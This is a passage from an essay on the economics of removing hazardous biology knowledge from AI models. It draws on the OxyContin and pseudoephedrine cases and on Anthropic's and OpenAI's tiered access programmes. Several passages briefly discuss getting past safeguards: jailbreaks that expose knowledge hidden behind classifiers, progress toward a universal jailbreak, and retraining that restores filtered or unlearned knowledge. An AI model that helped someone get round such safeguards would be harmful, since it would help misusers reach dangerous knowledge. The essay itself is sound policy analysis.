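William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019). They looked for the month when each trend changed direction. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. Heroin deaths rose most in places where people already had easy access to both heroin and opioids. The researchers estimated that for each death the new tablet prevented, one more person died from heroin.

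Neither study followed individual users, so both infer the switch from the timing and location of deaths. But the inference is persuasive, because two different methods agree and few other explanations would fit both the month and the places. The longer-term results look worse. Powell and Pacula (2020) argue in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* that the change helped illegal drug markets grow and evolve. Alpert, however, told the American Economic Association that the tablet might lead fewer people to start misusing opioids, a benefit that would take years to appear.

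The new tablet stayed on the market despite these findings. The patents and the FDA's ruling protected it from cheap copies of the original, regardless of what happened to people who had been crushing the old tablet. A restriction can therefore last for commercial and legal reasons while doing little for public safety, or even harming it.

### Cold medicine that didn't work

The decongestant pseudoephedrine is easy to turn into methamphetamine, and in the early 2000s thousands of Americans were doing this in homes and motel rooms. Oklahoma moved most pseudoephedrine tablets behind the pharmacy counter in 2004, and other states followed. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 extended the restriction to the whole country in 2006. Buyers have to show identification and sign a logbook, and they may buy no more than 9 grams in 30 days.

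Manufacturers wanted to keep a decongestant on open shelves, where people could pick it up without talking to a pharmacist. Pfizer introduced Sudafed PE in January 2005, replacing pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which methamphetamine makers can't use. Other brands made the same change. An FDA review had accepted phenylephrine decades earlier, so the companies didn't have to prove it worked.

Oral phenylephrine works badly or not at all, because the gut and liver break down nearly all of it before it reaches the nose. In 2007 Randy Hatton, Leslie Hendeles and colleagues at the University of Florida pooled the available trials and found that the standard 10-milligram dose was no better than a placebo at opening the nose. A 2015 trial by Eli Meltzer and colleagues gave 539 adults with hay fever either a placebo or phenylephrine at up to four times the standard dose, and no dose worked better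 than the placebo. In September 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that the evidence did not show oral phenylephrine to be effective, and in November 2024 the agency proposed to remove it from the list of permitted decongestants.

By then people had been buying phenylephrine for nearly 20 years. In 2022 Americans spent about $1.8 billion on products containing it and a little over $500 million on those containing pseudoephedrine. No competitor could win these customers by putting pseudoephedrine back on the open shelf, because the law applied to every manufacturer and shop. Buyers also had trouble noticing that phenylephrine was useless, because colds get better without treatment and many of the products contained a painkiller that did make people feel better.

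Phenylephrine still faced competition under the rule. Anyone who knew the difference could ask the pharmacist for pseudoephedrine, and effective nasal sprays remained on the open shelves. Yet phenylephrine far outsold pseudoephedrine, which suggests that a little inconvenience can protect an inferior product as long as every seller has to impose it.

In 2012 two small companies introduced Nexafed and Zephrex-D, pseudoephedrine tablets designed to be hard to turn into methamphetamine. Federal law kept them behind the counter with ordinary pseudoephedrine, so the safety feature the companies had paid for gave customers almost no benefit. The tablets never became serious rivals to the main brands. Purdue had also made a tamper-resistant tablet, but a regulator had removed the competitor that lacked this protection.

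The law moved methamphetamine production more than it reduced use. Police found about 24,000 home laboratories and related sites in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007. The number then rose to about 15,000 in 2010, as people learned to make small batches in a bottle and hired others to buy the legal limit at one shop after another. Spreading purchases this way closely resembles splitting a DNA order between suppliers. Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg compared states that adopted their rules on different dates, and found that the rules reduced the number of laboratories by 36 per cent but did not detectably reduce methamphetamine use. Mexican producers supplied most of the drug, and when Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, they switched to a different starting chemical.

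Fewer home laboratories still meant fewer fires, fewer poisoned children and less toxic waste in American homes. This was a real gain, though smaller than the law's supporters had hoped. People with colds bore part of the cost, spending billions of dollars on pills that didn't relieve their congestion.

### Which of these supports an AI developer has

No rule like the one on pseudoephedrine requires AI developers to filter their training data, so those that have filtered it did so while their rivals remained free not to. Customers also face no equivalent of the American condition on research grants. A rule would work less completely for AI than it did for these drugs, because people can keep copying an unfiltered open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, whereas pharmacies ran out of the old OxyContin after Purdue stopped shipping it.

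AI developers have some private incentive to filter out hazardous knowledge, but it is weak. Adobe could offer customers protection from copyright claims, but a developer that removes hazardous virology has nothing comparable to sell. It does share the DNA manufacturers' worry about a disaster that discredits the whole industry. Filtering also took under 1 per cent of the computing in EleutherAI's experiment, about as small a share as checking adds to the cost of a DNA order. But an AI developer also competes with companies that give their models away, and some of these companies may care much less about the industry's reputation.

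An AI developer could most clearly rely on few buyers noticing a narrow restriction. If hazardous virology comes up in one conversation in 1,000 or fewer, most customers of a narrowly filtered assistant will never discover the gap. Unlike buyers of phenylephrine, they would still get what they paid for. Customers would no longer get what they paid for if the developer removed a whole field, such as medicine, and let the model produce made-up answers, because most of them could not easily recognise a fluent wrong answer. Training the model to say when it lacks the relevant knowledge would avoid the deception but also make the gap visible. Specialists would find the gap anyway, and a competitor could publish a test showing it within days of the model's release.

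The harm that follows a restriction depends on what people use instead. Heroin was more dangerous than the tablets it replaced, and Mexican producers could supply more methamphetamine than home laboratories. A person who gives up on a filtered hosted assistant will probably turn to an open-weight model, which is usually some months behind the best hosted models and so offers less help. But nobody monitors what that person asks a model running on a private computer, so a filter on a hosted model could drive the most determined misusers away from a service where a company might have noticed them.

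## Can the sensitive knowledge be kept from most users and sold to vetted ones?

An AI developer could sell the public a model without dual-use knowledge and sell a complete one to scientists it has vetted. It would then keep many of the customers it would otherwise lose. Pseudoephedrine has stayed on the American market under a similar arrangement, in which anyone with identification can buy it from a pharmacist. Economists have found that a company can earn more by also selling a deliberately reduced version of its product than by selling only the full one.

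### Why a company would damage its own product

*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes manufacturers that spoil part of their output so that they can charge different customers different prices. One of its examples is a cheap laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), the printer ran at half the speed of IBM's standard model, and *PC Magazine* found that the two were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheap one down. Tech Monitor reported instead that the $1,500 printer had a slower engine from another manufacturer, but that owners could convert it to the faster model.

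Suppose 100 offices and 100 small businesses want a printer, and either version costs IBM $1,000 to make. These figures are invented, except for the $1,500.

| Buyer | Would pay for the fast printer | Would pay for the slow printer |
|---|---|---|
| Office | $2,600 | $1,700 |
| Small business | $1,600 | $1,500 |

If IBM sells only the fast printer, it does best by charging $2,600 and selling to the offices alone, for a profit of $160,000. Now it adds the slow printer at $1,500. An office that bought the slow one would get it for $200 less than it was worth to that office, so IBM has to offer at least as good a deal on the fast one and can charge no more than $2,400. Its profit is

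$$100 \times (\$2{,}400 - \$1{,}000) + 100 \times (\$1{,}500 - \$1{,}000) = \$190{,}000$$

IBM earns $30,000 more, the offices save $200 each, and the small businesses get a printer they would not otherwise have had. Deneckere and McAfee showed that damaging a product can leave nobody worse off, as in this example.

It doesn't always pay. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out the exact condition. Let $v$ be the value of the full product to a customer, $\lambda(v)$ the value of the damaged one to the same customer, and $c$ the cost of supplying either. Selling both versions is profitable if

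$$\frac{\lambda(v)-c}{v-c}$$

falls as $v$ rises, around the price that the seller would charge for the full product alone. In other words, the damage has to hurt the customers who pay most by proportionately more. In the printer example the ratio is 0.83 for small businesses and 0.44 for offices. If it were 0.83 for both, the offices would value the slow printer at about $2,333, and IBM could charge them only $1,767 for the fast one. Its profit from selling both would be about $127,000, less than it earned from the fast printer alone.

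By McAfee's reasoning, a damaged version works best when it keeps everything ordinary customers want and lacks only what the high-paying ones want. The Home edition of Windows XP came close, since it mainly lacked features for large office networks. Intel's 486SX processor also came close. Its unit for fast decimal arithmetic was switched off, and it was priced at $258, compared with $588 for the full chip (Tredennick 1991). McAfee (2006), in *£ecture$ on Pri¢ing*, doubts that Sony gained by selling a partly locked 74-minute recording disc as a 60-minute one, because most buyers probably valued the discs roughly in proportion to their length.

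### An assistant with one subject missing

An assistant without hazardous virology resembles Windows XP Home much more than Sony's disc. Suppose a developer has 990 ordinary subscribers who would pay $30 a month for an assistant with or without that knowledge. Another 10 customers are virologists, who would pay $200 for the full model but only $30 for the reduced one. If we ignore the cost of computing, a single full model earns the most at $30, which brings in $30,000. With two versions the developer earns

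$$990 \times \$30 + 10 \times \$200 = \$31{,}700$$

The gain disappears if the developer removes too much knowledge. Suppose it removes all biology, so that ordinary subscribers can't ask about their blood tests and would pay only $26. Revenue then falls to $27,740, even with the virologists paying $200. Selling two versions earns more than selling one only if the removal lowers what ordinary subscribers would pay by less than about $1.72 a month.

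IBM let customers sort themselves, because anyone willing to pay for speed could have it. An AI developer can't rely on that, because a person planning an attack might also pay $200. The developer has to turn away some willing buyers and prevent approved ones from sharing their accounts. McAfee would call this direct price discrimination, in which the seller's offer depends on who the customer is. It costs more to run than a price list because the developer has to pay for the checking.

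The theory also assumes a seller with some market power. McAfee points out that under competition only the full product would be sold, since damaging a product saves its maker nothing. If a rival sold a comparable full model to everyone at $30, the virologists would not pay $200. The access programme would still help the developer keep them as customers at the rival's price. That is a weaker reason to offer two versions, but it may be the more realistic one.

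### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has come closest to testing this arrangement, although it didn't remove any knowledge. On 9 June 2026 it launched the same new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

Fable 5 therefore had the biological knowledge, but classifiers kept that knowledge from the public. They flagged requests about biology, chemistry and hacking, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user saw a notice each time. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It now blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers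 and because the new model was good at practical science. In one test, the model outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers. Users reported harmless requests setting off the safeguards and some sessions stopping partway through a task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, which also quoted a joke that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. A more general complaint came from the blogger Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, who accused the company of making strong claims about biological danger on thin public evidence and feared that the result would be regulation that delays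 new treatments. There is something to the point about evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's tests on a later version, notes that the company relied largely on subjective evidence about chemical and biological risks and disclosed no independent assessment of them.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the original classifier had a wide safety margin, so it caught many requests that were almost certainly innocent. Anthropic had known this would frustrate people, but refining the classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. It rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, described the harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. Fable 5 could then interpret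 laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help students. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Access for scientists took longer. In late August, Anthropic offered research laboratories 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in *Expanding support for scientists*, but biologists and chemists were still limited to the Opus models for their professional work. The company had by then enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government, and it gave details in September, when it launched improved versions of both models. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research.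 It also describes a similar programme for cyber defenders. Only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then. By November both programmes covered its successor, Mythos 5.2.

### What the case says about demand

The model in the Fable 5 case always had the knowledge, so the case is evidence about what customers want, not about what happens when a developer removes knowledge. Blocking nearly a whole field annoyed people enough that Anthropic spent weeks narrowing the block. As in the subscription example, Anthropic first restored access for everyday health and teaching, which matter to many customers, and handled professional research through a separate programme.

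The case also allows a rough check on how many people a narrow removal would affect. Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no request passed to the weaker model, for hacking, biology or any other reason. Even if biology had accounted for all the rest, a cut of 85 per cent would leave

$$5\% \times 0.15 = 0.75\%$$

or about one session in 130. The true share should be lower, because some of the blocked requests were about hacking. On the other hand, biologists who know that a model won't help them may stop asking, and people who use Claude mainly for programming aren't typical of everyone who uses an assistant.

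The number of customers who left would be more informative, but Anthropic hasn't published it. It would also be hard to interpret, because American export controls interrupted access to the new models within weeks of the launch, and customers outside the United States may have left for that reason alone. Turner, in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*, reported that the company was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide after the government lifted the controls.

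The case is a poor guide to how customers would react to a knowledge-limited model, for two reasons. Blocked users still got an answer from another capable model, which Anthropic reasonably considers much better than a refusal. The company could also correct its mistake within two months, probably much sooner than if it had filtered nearly all biology out of the training data.

Later test results suggest that the restricted version lost little for most purposes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a set of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. The gap was wider on one programming test, where Fable 5.1 had scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 had scored 60.9. Blocks on hacking probably interfere with ordinary programming more than blocks on virology do with ordinary science.

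Anthropic also didn't charge vetted customers more. In June it priced both versions at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Mythos 5.2 started at $8 and $40. An approved virologist who would have paid far more got the full model at the public price. So the company evidently didn't have the motive that Deneckere and McAfee described, though it could introduce a premium later.

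Anthropic may have had another commercial interest in the full model. While outside biologists were limited to Opus, Anthropic was using its Mythos models to design proteins. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents this work as part of a larger effort to speed up drug development. A developer with its own drug research gains an advantage over other laboratories whenever it withholds its best model from them. Anthropic called opening access to scientists one of its highest priorities, and nothing suggests that it delayed access to gain this advantage. A developer that removed the sensitive knowledge from every copy of its model would also have to give up research like Anthropic's protein design, which is a reason to prefer keeping a full version alongside a restricted one.

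### OpenAI's model for biologists

Trusted access is older than Fable 5. When Anthropic first used classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it exempted some users after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. OpenAI has built a separate product around trusted access.

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model trained to be better at biology, chemistry and drug discovery than its general models, and offered it only to approved organisations. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) lists Amgen and Moderna among the first customers. To qualify, organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved people in a secure environment. The programme began with large American customers and opened to eligible organisations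 worldwide on 11 September.

To a buyer, this is the same arrangement, with one model for everyone and a better one for vetted biologists. OpenAI created it by adding skill to the restricted model, GPT-Rosalind, so the ordinary model doesn't necessarily lack biological knowledge. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model, on 6 of 11 kinds of laboratory research task, most clearly on designing the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment. A scientist who failed the vetting would have had a weaker model for those six kinds of task but lost little or nothing on the other five.

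OpenAI hasn't yet shown that biologists will pay a premium for access. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that use during the preview didn't count against customers' existing credits. Published prices took effect only on 5 October. Through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI also gives free access to selected developers and governments working on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Removing the knowledge altogether would harm the public most by depriving these users of it.

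### Two models for the price of one

Classifiers make it cheap to sell two versions, because the developer trains one model and changes only the classifiers around it. But both versions still contain the knowledge, and a jailbreak can expose it. Sharp once sold a cheap DVD player with a similar weakness. It could play European discs, but a plastic cover on the remote control hid the button needed to play them, and enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover. To put the knowledge out of reach, the developer needs a public model that doesn't contain it and a second model that does, without paying for two complete training runs.

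Kyle O'Brien, who led EleutherAI's filtering study, has suggested pretraining one model on filtered text and then making a copy. The original would go through ordinary post-training and serve more than 99 per cent of users. O'Brien thinks its knowledge of biology might be enough for a first-year doctoral student. The copy would continue pretraining on both the removed text and other sensitive material, then go through its own post-training. Only registered users, such as biologists, could use it.

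The weakness that Maiwald and colleagues found in filtering helps the developer here. If an attacker can restore missing knowledge cheaply, so can the developer, who already has the removed text. The computing needed for training rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so if the first run cost $1 billion and the filter removed 2 per cent of the text, one pass through the removed text would cost about $20 million. The developer also has to do the post-training twice, which could cost more than restoring the knowledge because developers now use a great deal of computing for that stage.

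Another approach is to train the model on everything but control where the knowledge is stored. In 2025 Anthropic showed that training can confine dual-use knowledge to a removable subset of a model's weights. After training, the developer can delete those weights to get a model with limited knowledge, or keep them to get a complete one.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), a newer method that the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic in 2026. The developer adds extra artificial neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into removable modules, one for each sensitive subject. The rest of the network learns general knowledge from ordinary text in the usual way.

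When the model reads a virology paper during training, it uses both its general knowledge and its virology module to predict the next word. But the training adjusts only the module:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{virology}} = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_{\text{virology}}}, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{general}} = 0$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of weights, $L$ measures how wrong the prediction was, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The zero means the general weights are frozen while the model trains on a virology paper. The model still uses them to predict the paper's text, but they can't store anything from it. What the model learns about viruses therefore builds up in the module, which the developer can later delete.

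The researchers used four subjects, and each module can be included or left out independently, so a single training run gives $2^4 = 16$ possible models. A hospital's version might include virology but not hacking, and a security company's the reverse. Offering the same choice with filtering would take 16 separate training runs.

The first test used children's stories labelled by topic. With a topic's module deleted, the model performed almost identically to one trained without that topic. The second test used web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance did not suffer. When an attacker retrained the model on a small amount of the missing material, the deleted knowledge was about as hard to recover as it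 was from a model trained on filtered data, but it was easy to recover from a model treated with unlearning.

The third test repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and the difference between having a module and lacking it widened as the models grew. That is encouraging, but even the largest model was far smaller than a leading commercial one. The tests also measured only how well the models predicted text, not how useful a complete version would be to a working virologist or how much a reduced one would help an attacker. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

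GRAM still requires developers to identify hazardous text, since they have to specify which passages go to which module during training. It also can't easily separate an ability that is mostly general skill. A rare programming language is easy to confine to a module because little else depends on it. But writing exploits depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, as Moonshot's experience suggests, and deleting a hacking module would leave that skill in place. A company that sold several of the 16 versions would also have to test each one for safety and quality.

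If either method works for a commercial model, it could change the break-even calculation considerably. In the earlier example, a company with revenue of $10 billion lost $100 million of sales and spent $20 million on filtering. Suppose that an access programme keeps four fifths of the customers who would have left, and that restoring the knowledge for them costs $20 million:

$$\$20\text{m (lost sales)} + \$20\text{m (filtering)} + \$20\text{m (second version)} = \$60\text{m}$$

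The cost halves, so a company that expects to pay for 5 per cent of the harm would gain from removal if it prevented $1.2 billion of harm, down from $2.4 billion. These figures leave out the cost of vetting and any harm from the full version reaching people who would misuse it.

### Theft and dishonest customers

If somebody stole the full model, the public would have gained little from the reduced one. Removing the knowledge from every copy avoids this risk. But a company that relies on classifiers is much more exposed to theft than one that offers both versions, because every copy of its model contains the knowledge. If O'Brien is right that 99 per cent of users could do without the full version, a company would need to run it on only a small fraction of its computers and could guard those more closely. With GRAM, it could also store the modules apart from the general weights. A thief who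 copied only the public model would still have to restore the missing knowledge, though that may take little computing.

Vetting can fail even if nobody steals anything. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and such a person would pass most checks. An access programme can reduce this danger but not remove it. The developer knows who its approved users are and can record their requests, which gives a dishonest insider some reason to look elsewhere.

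### The laboratories that fail the test

Vetting favours large organisations. A drug company already has compliance staff and secure computers, while a biologist with two students may have neither. OpenAI began with enterprise customers in one country, and Anthropic's September programme was limited to American organisations. Small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries could therefore end up with weaker tools than their competitors, even though hardly any of them would misuse better ones. Some will turn to open-weight models, which they can use without being vetted.

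Checking a person's identity costs relatively little, judging by the DNA trade. Anthropic also verifies the heads of academic laboratories for its discounted subscriptions, but didn't let them use Fable for professional biology. It is harder to ensure that nobody else at the laboratory can use the account and that the laboratory's computers are secure. A university could do this for all its laboratories, as many do for dangerous materials, or the developer could let small laboratories use the full model only on its own monitored system. Either would help, but researchers with no institution would probably still be left out.

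Modules might also let a developer grant access to only part of the sensitive knowledge. After a lighter check, for example, the developer could give a laboratory that studies plant viruses a version with some virology but nothing about human pathogens. Nobody has shown that modules can divide a subject so finely.

### If classifiers are good enough

The most practical objection to removing the knowledge is that classifiers already let a company sell two versions, so removal adds work for little gain. This extends Jerry Wei's case for classifiers over filtering. Fable 5 gives the objection some support. In a bug bounty before its launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its hacking safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, which would let a user work as though the safeguards weren't there. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and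 Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible.

For a company, the most relevant reply is that classifiers have commercial costs too. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology at launch because the model behind the classifier was dangerous and the company didn't yet trust a narrower block. If the public model had lacked hazardous virology knowledge, a dangerous request that got past the classifier would have mattered less, and Anthropic might have let people ask about their blood tests from the start. Making the classifier strict enough for Fable 5 also led the company to keep all customers' traffic on these models for 30 days to spot complicated attacks. Business customers objected, so Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them to develop a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

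Removing virology from the model would have solved only part of this. Anthropic also kept the data to catch hackers and people copying the model, and those problems would remain. A public model with a search tool would also still need some classifier for biology.

Even so, classifiers and missing knowledge fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to use both. A company that already has an access programme has done the vetting and found the customers who need the full model, so the extra cost of removal is mainly the filtering or the modules. A company that publishes weights could gain more, because it could release the version without the modules and sell the complete one through its own service, where classifiers and account checks still work.

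## What rules or liabilities would make removal pay?

Each company in the two-company game left hazardous virology in its model because it expected to pay for only 5 per cent of the harm. The same invented figures show how large that share would have to be for removal to be the better choice.

Removing the subject prevents $1 billion of expected harm and costs $20 million in filtering. If the rival removes it too, the company loses $20 million of sales and forgoes the $100 million it could have taken from the rival. With $\theta$ for the internalised share of harm and amounts in millions of dollars, removal is then better if

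$$1{,}000\,\theta - 20 - 20 > 100, \quad \text{that is, if } \theta > 0.14$$

If the rival leaves the subject in, the company that removes it loses $100 million of sales, and the condition is

$$1{,}000\,\theta - 20 - 100 > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } \theta > 0.12$$

Removal is the better choice above 14 per cent, whatever the rival does. The table shows how many millions of dollars a company gains or loses by removing the knowledge instead of leaving it in.

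| Share of harm the company pays for | Rival leaves the knowledge in | Rival removes it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −70 | −90 |
| 12% | 0 | −20 |
| 14% | 20 | 0 |
| 20% | 80 | 60 |

A company that pays for 5 per cent is therefore up to $90 million short. A government could make up the difference by raising the share, by offering a tax credit or contract worth more than $90 million to a company that removes the subject, or by imposing an equally large penalty on one that doesn't. Removal could also be made cheaper. If each company spent another $20 million on an access programme that kept four fifths of the affected customers, removal would cost it $64 million instead of $140 million, and the threshold would fall to 6.4 per cent.

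A rule that binds both companies can make removal pay without closing this gap, because neither can take the other's customers by selling the unrestricted product. Each ends up $10 million better off than if both had left the knowledge in. Any company that expects to pay for more than 4 per cent of the harm would gain from such a rule, much like the DNA manufacturers that asked for compulsory screening.

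### Liability for what customers do

Companies probably bear a smaller share of the harm from biological attacks than from hacking. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of AI and biological threats, observe that companies have a reason to spend on cybersecurity because they are often attacked. The harm from a biological attack falls almost entirely on the public.

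Victims of an attack planned with a chatbot would probably have to sue the chatbot's developer for negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers owe a duty of care to their customers and perhaps to third parties, but that victims may struggle to show that the harm was foreseeable. A developer could also argue that a user who jailbroke the model broke the chain of causation. The developer would have to prove who the user was, that they jailbroke the model, and possibly that its safeguards had been adequate.

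In principle, negligence law could give companies a strong incentive to remove knowledge. American judges often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Under that test, a company would be negligent if it left the knowledge in when spending $120 million on removal would have prevented $1 billion of expected harm. It could then owe for all the harm, while a company that removed the knowledge might owe nothing.

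Showing that its competitors hadn't filtered either would not help the developer much. In another of Hand's cases, from 1932, the court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although most tugs of the time carried none. Victims could also cite GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 review that lists pretraining data filtering as one of five safeguards in current use. But a developer with good classifiers would reply that it had taken a different reasonable precaution, and a court might well agree.

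The size of a possible disaster is a harder problem. The $1 billion of expected harm could be a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. If victims win with probability $q$, and the company has assets $A$ to pay for damage $D$ larger than those assets, the share it expects to pay is

$$\theta = q \times \frac{A}{D}$$

A company with $100 billion would pay for at most 10 per cent of the damage, even if it were certain to lose in court, because bankruptcy protects its owners from the rest. If victims had an even chance of winning, the company would need $280 billion for its expected payment to reach 14 per cent of the damage.

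In 2024 Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have caused an uninsurable disaster. The developer would then pay for part of the larger risk while it still had money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. This means that victims would not have to prove negligence, the law would cap the total, and the developer alone would be liable. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but with a $10 billion cap the developer would pay at most 1 per cent of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster. It is unclear whether a deliberate attack by a customer would count as an accident.

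American policy may be moving away from holding developers liable. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Such a law could reduce developers' share of liability for misuse to almost nothing, much as a 2005 law did for gun makers.

EU product liability law is becoming somewhat stricter. EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. Under it, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for a defect without being negligent. The maker remains liable even if a third party's act contributed to the damage. Victims would still have to convince a court that virology knowledge made a general assistant defective. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity,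 which could protect some open-weight developers.

Neither system would put much pressure on a foreign developer with few assets in the victim's country. An American court can rule against a Chinese company, but the victim may have trouble collecting the money.

### Insurance and safe harbours

Insurance can turn the remote risk of a lawsuit into a yearly cost. *Operational Agency* (2026) expects AI liability insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, with premiums that depend on specific safety practices. If an insurer covered 5 per cent of the harm in the two-company example and priced the risk accurately, a filter would save the company $50 million a year in premiums, but it would save nothing if the insurer charged everyone the same. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that such uniform pricing leads to moral hazard, in which insured companies take less care because someone else pays.

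Compulsory insurance could also help when damages would bankrupt a company, because the company would pay premiums in advance to cover damage beyond its own assets. But no private insurer could cover a $1 trillion epidemic. The reinsurer Swiss Re put the world's insured losses from natural catastrophes in 2024 at $137 billion. Insurers would also struggle to set a discount for filtering, because they have no claims history from which to estimate how much it helps.

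A safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they meet a standard, may be more promising. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) proposed clarifying liability for biological harms through a certification programme at NIST. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, proposes protecting developers that submit their models for testing and address the risks found.

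Suppose $2 billion of expected harm would remain after removal, and each company would pay for 5 per cent of it. A safe harbour open only to companies that remove the knowledge would save each of them another $100 million. With the original $50 million, removal would be worth $150 million, more than the $140 million threshold. But a protected company would no longer have a financial reason to prevent the remaining $2 billion of harm. Neither proposal requires removal, so a developer might qualify with classifiers alone.

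### What American and European laws require

Congress has passed no safety requirements for AI models, and state laws go only a little further. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe California's law of September 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, from December 2025, also requires safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither law requires removal. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a ninetieth of the gap in the two-company example.

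California's law can apply to companies based outside the state, and the provisions that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe make no exception for open weights. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, so a smaller foreign developer could publish a capable model without being covered.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion,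 the maximum fine is $300 million. If removing a subject fell $90 million short of paying for itself, the company would still remove it if it thought that leaving it in carried more than a 30 per cent chance of the maximum fine.

That chance is probably close to zero for a hosted assistant with good classifiers, because European law doesn't require filtering. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists filtering training data as one of eight examples of suitable measures, along with monitoring requests, training a model to refuse and limiting access to vetted users. The example it gives for filtering is data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, and it doesn't mention hazardous knowledge.

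The code could matter more for open-weight models. It requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. Refusals and classifiers clearly fail that test once anyone can download the weights, which leaves a developer with few options besides filtering or keeping the weights private. It is doubtful that filtering would pass, because an attacker can easily restore some kinds of missing knowledge. The code also commits companies to withdraw or recall a model whose risks become unacceptable, which they can't do once they have published the weights.

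Another clause exempts a developer from protecting its model against theft if people can already download a more capable one. This reflects a version of the argument that restraint is pointless when others offer the same thing. If a filtering rule had a similar exemption, each new open-weight release could weaken the rule for everyone else.

The Act covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU, but it is harder to enforce against those with little European business to lose. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that open-source models are exempt from the transparency rules only if they pose no systemic risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Licence terms are a weak substitute for regulation, since Chinese military researchers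 allegedly used Meta's open models despite an explicit ban.

### Checking that the knowledge is gone

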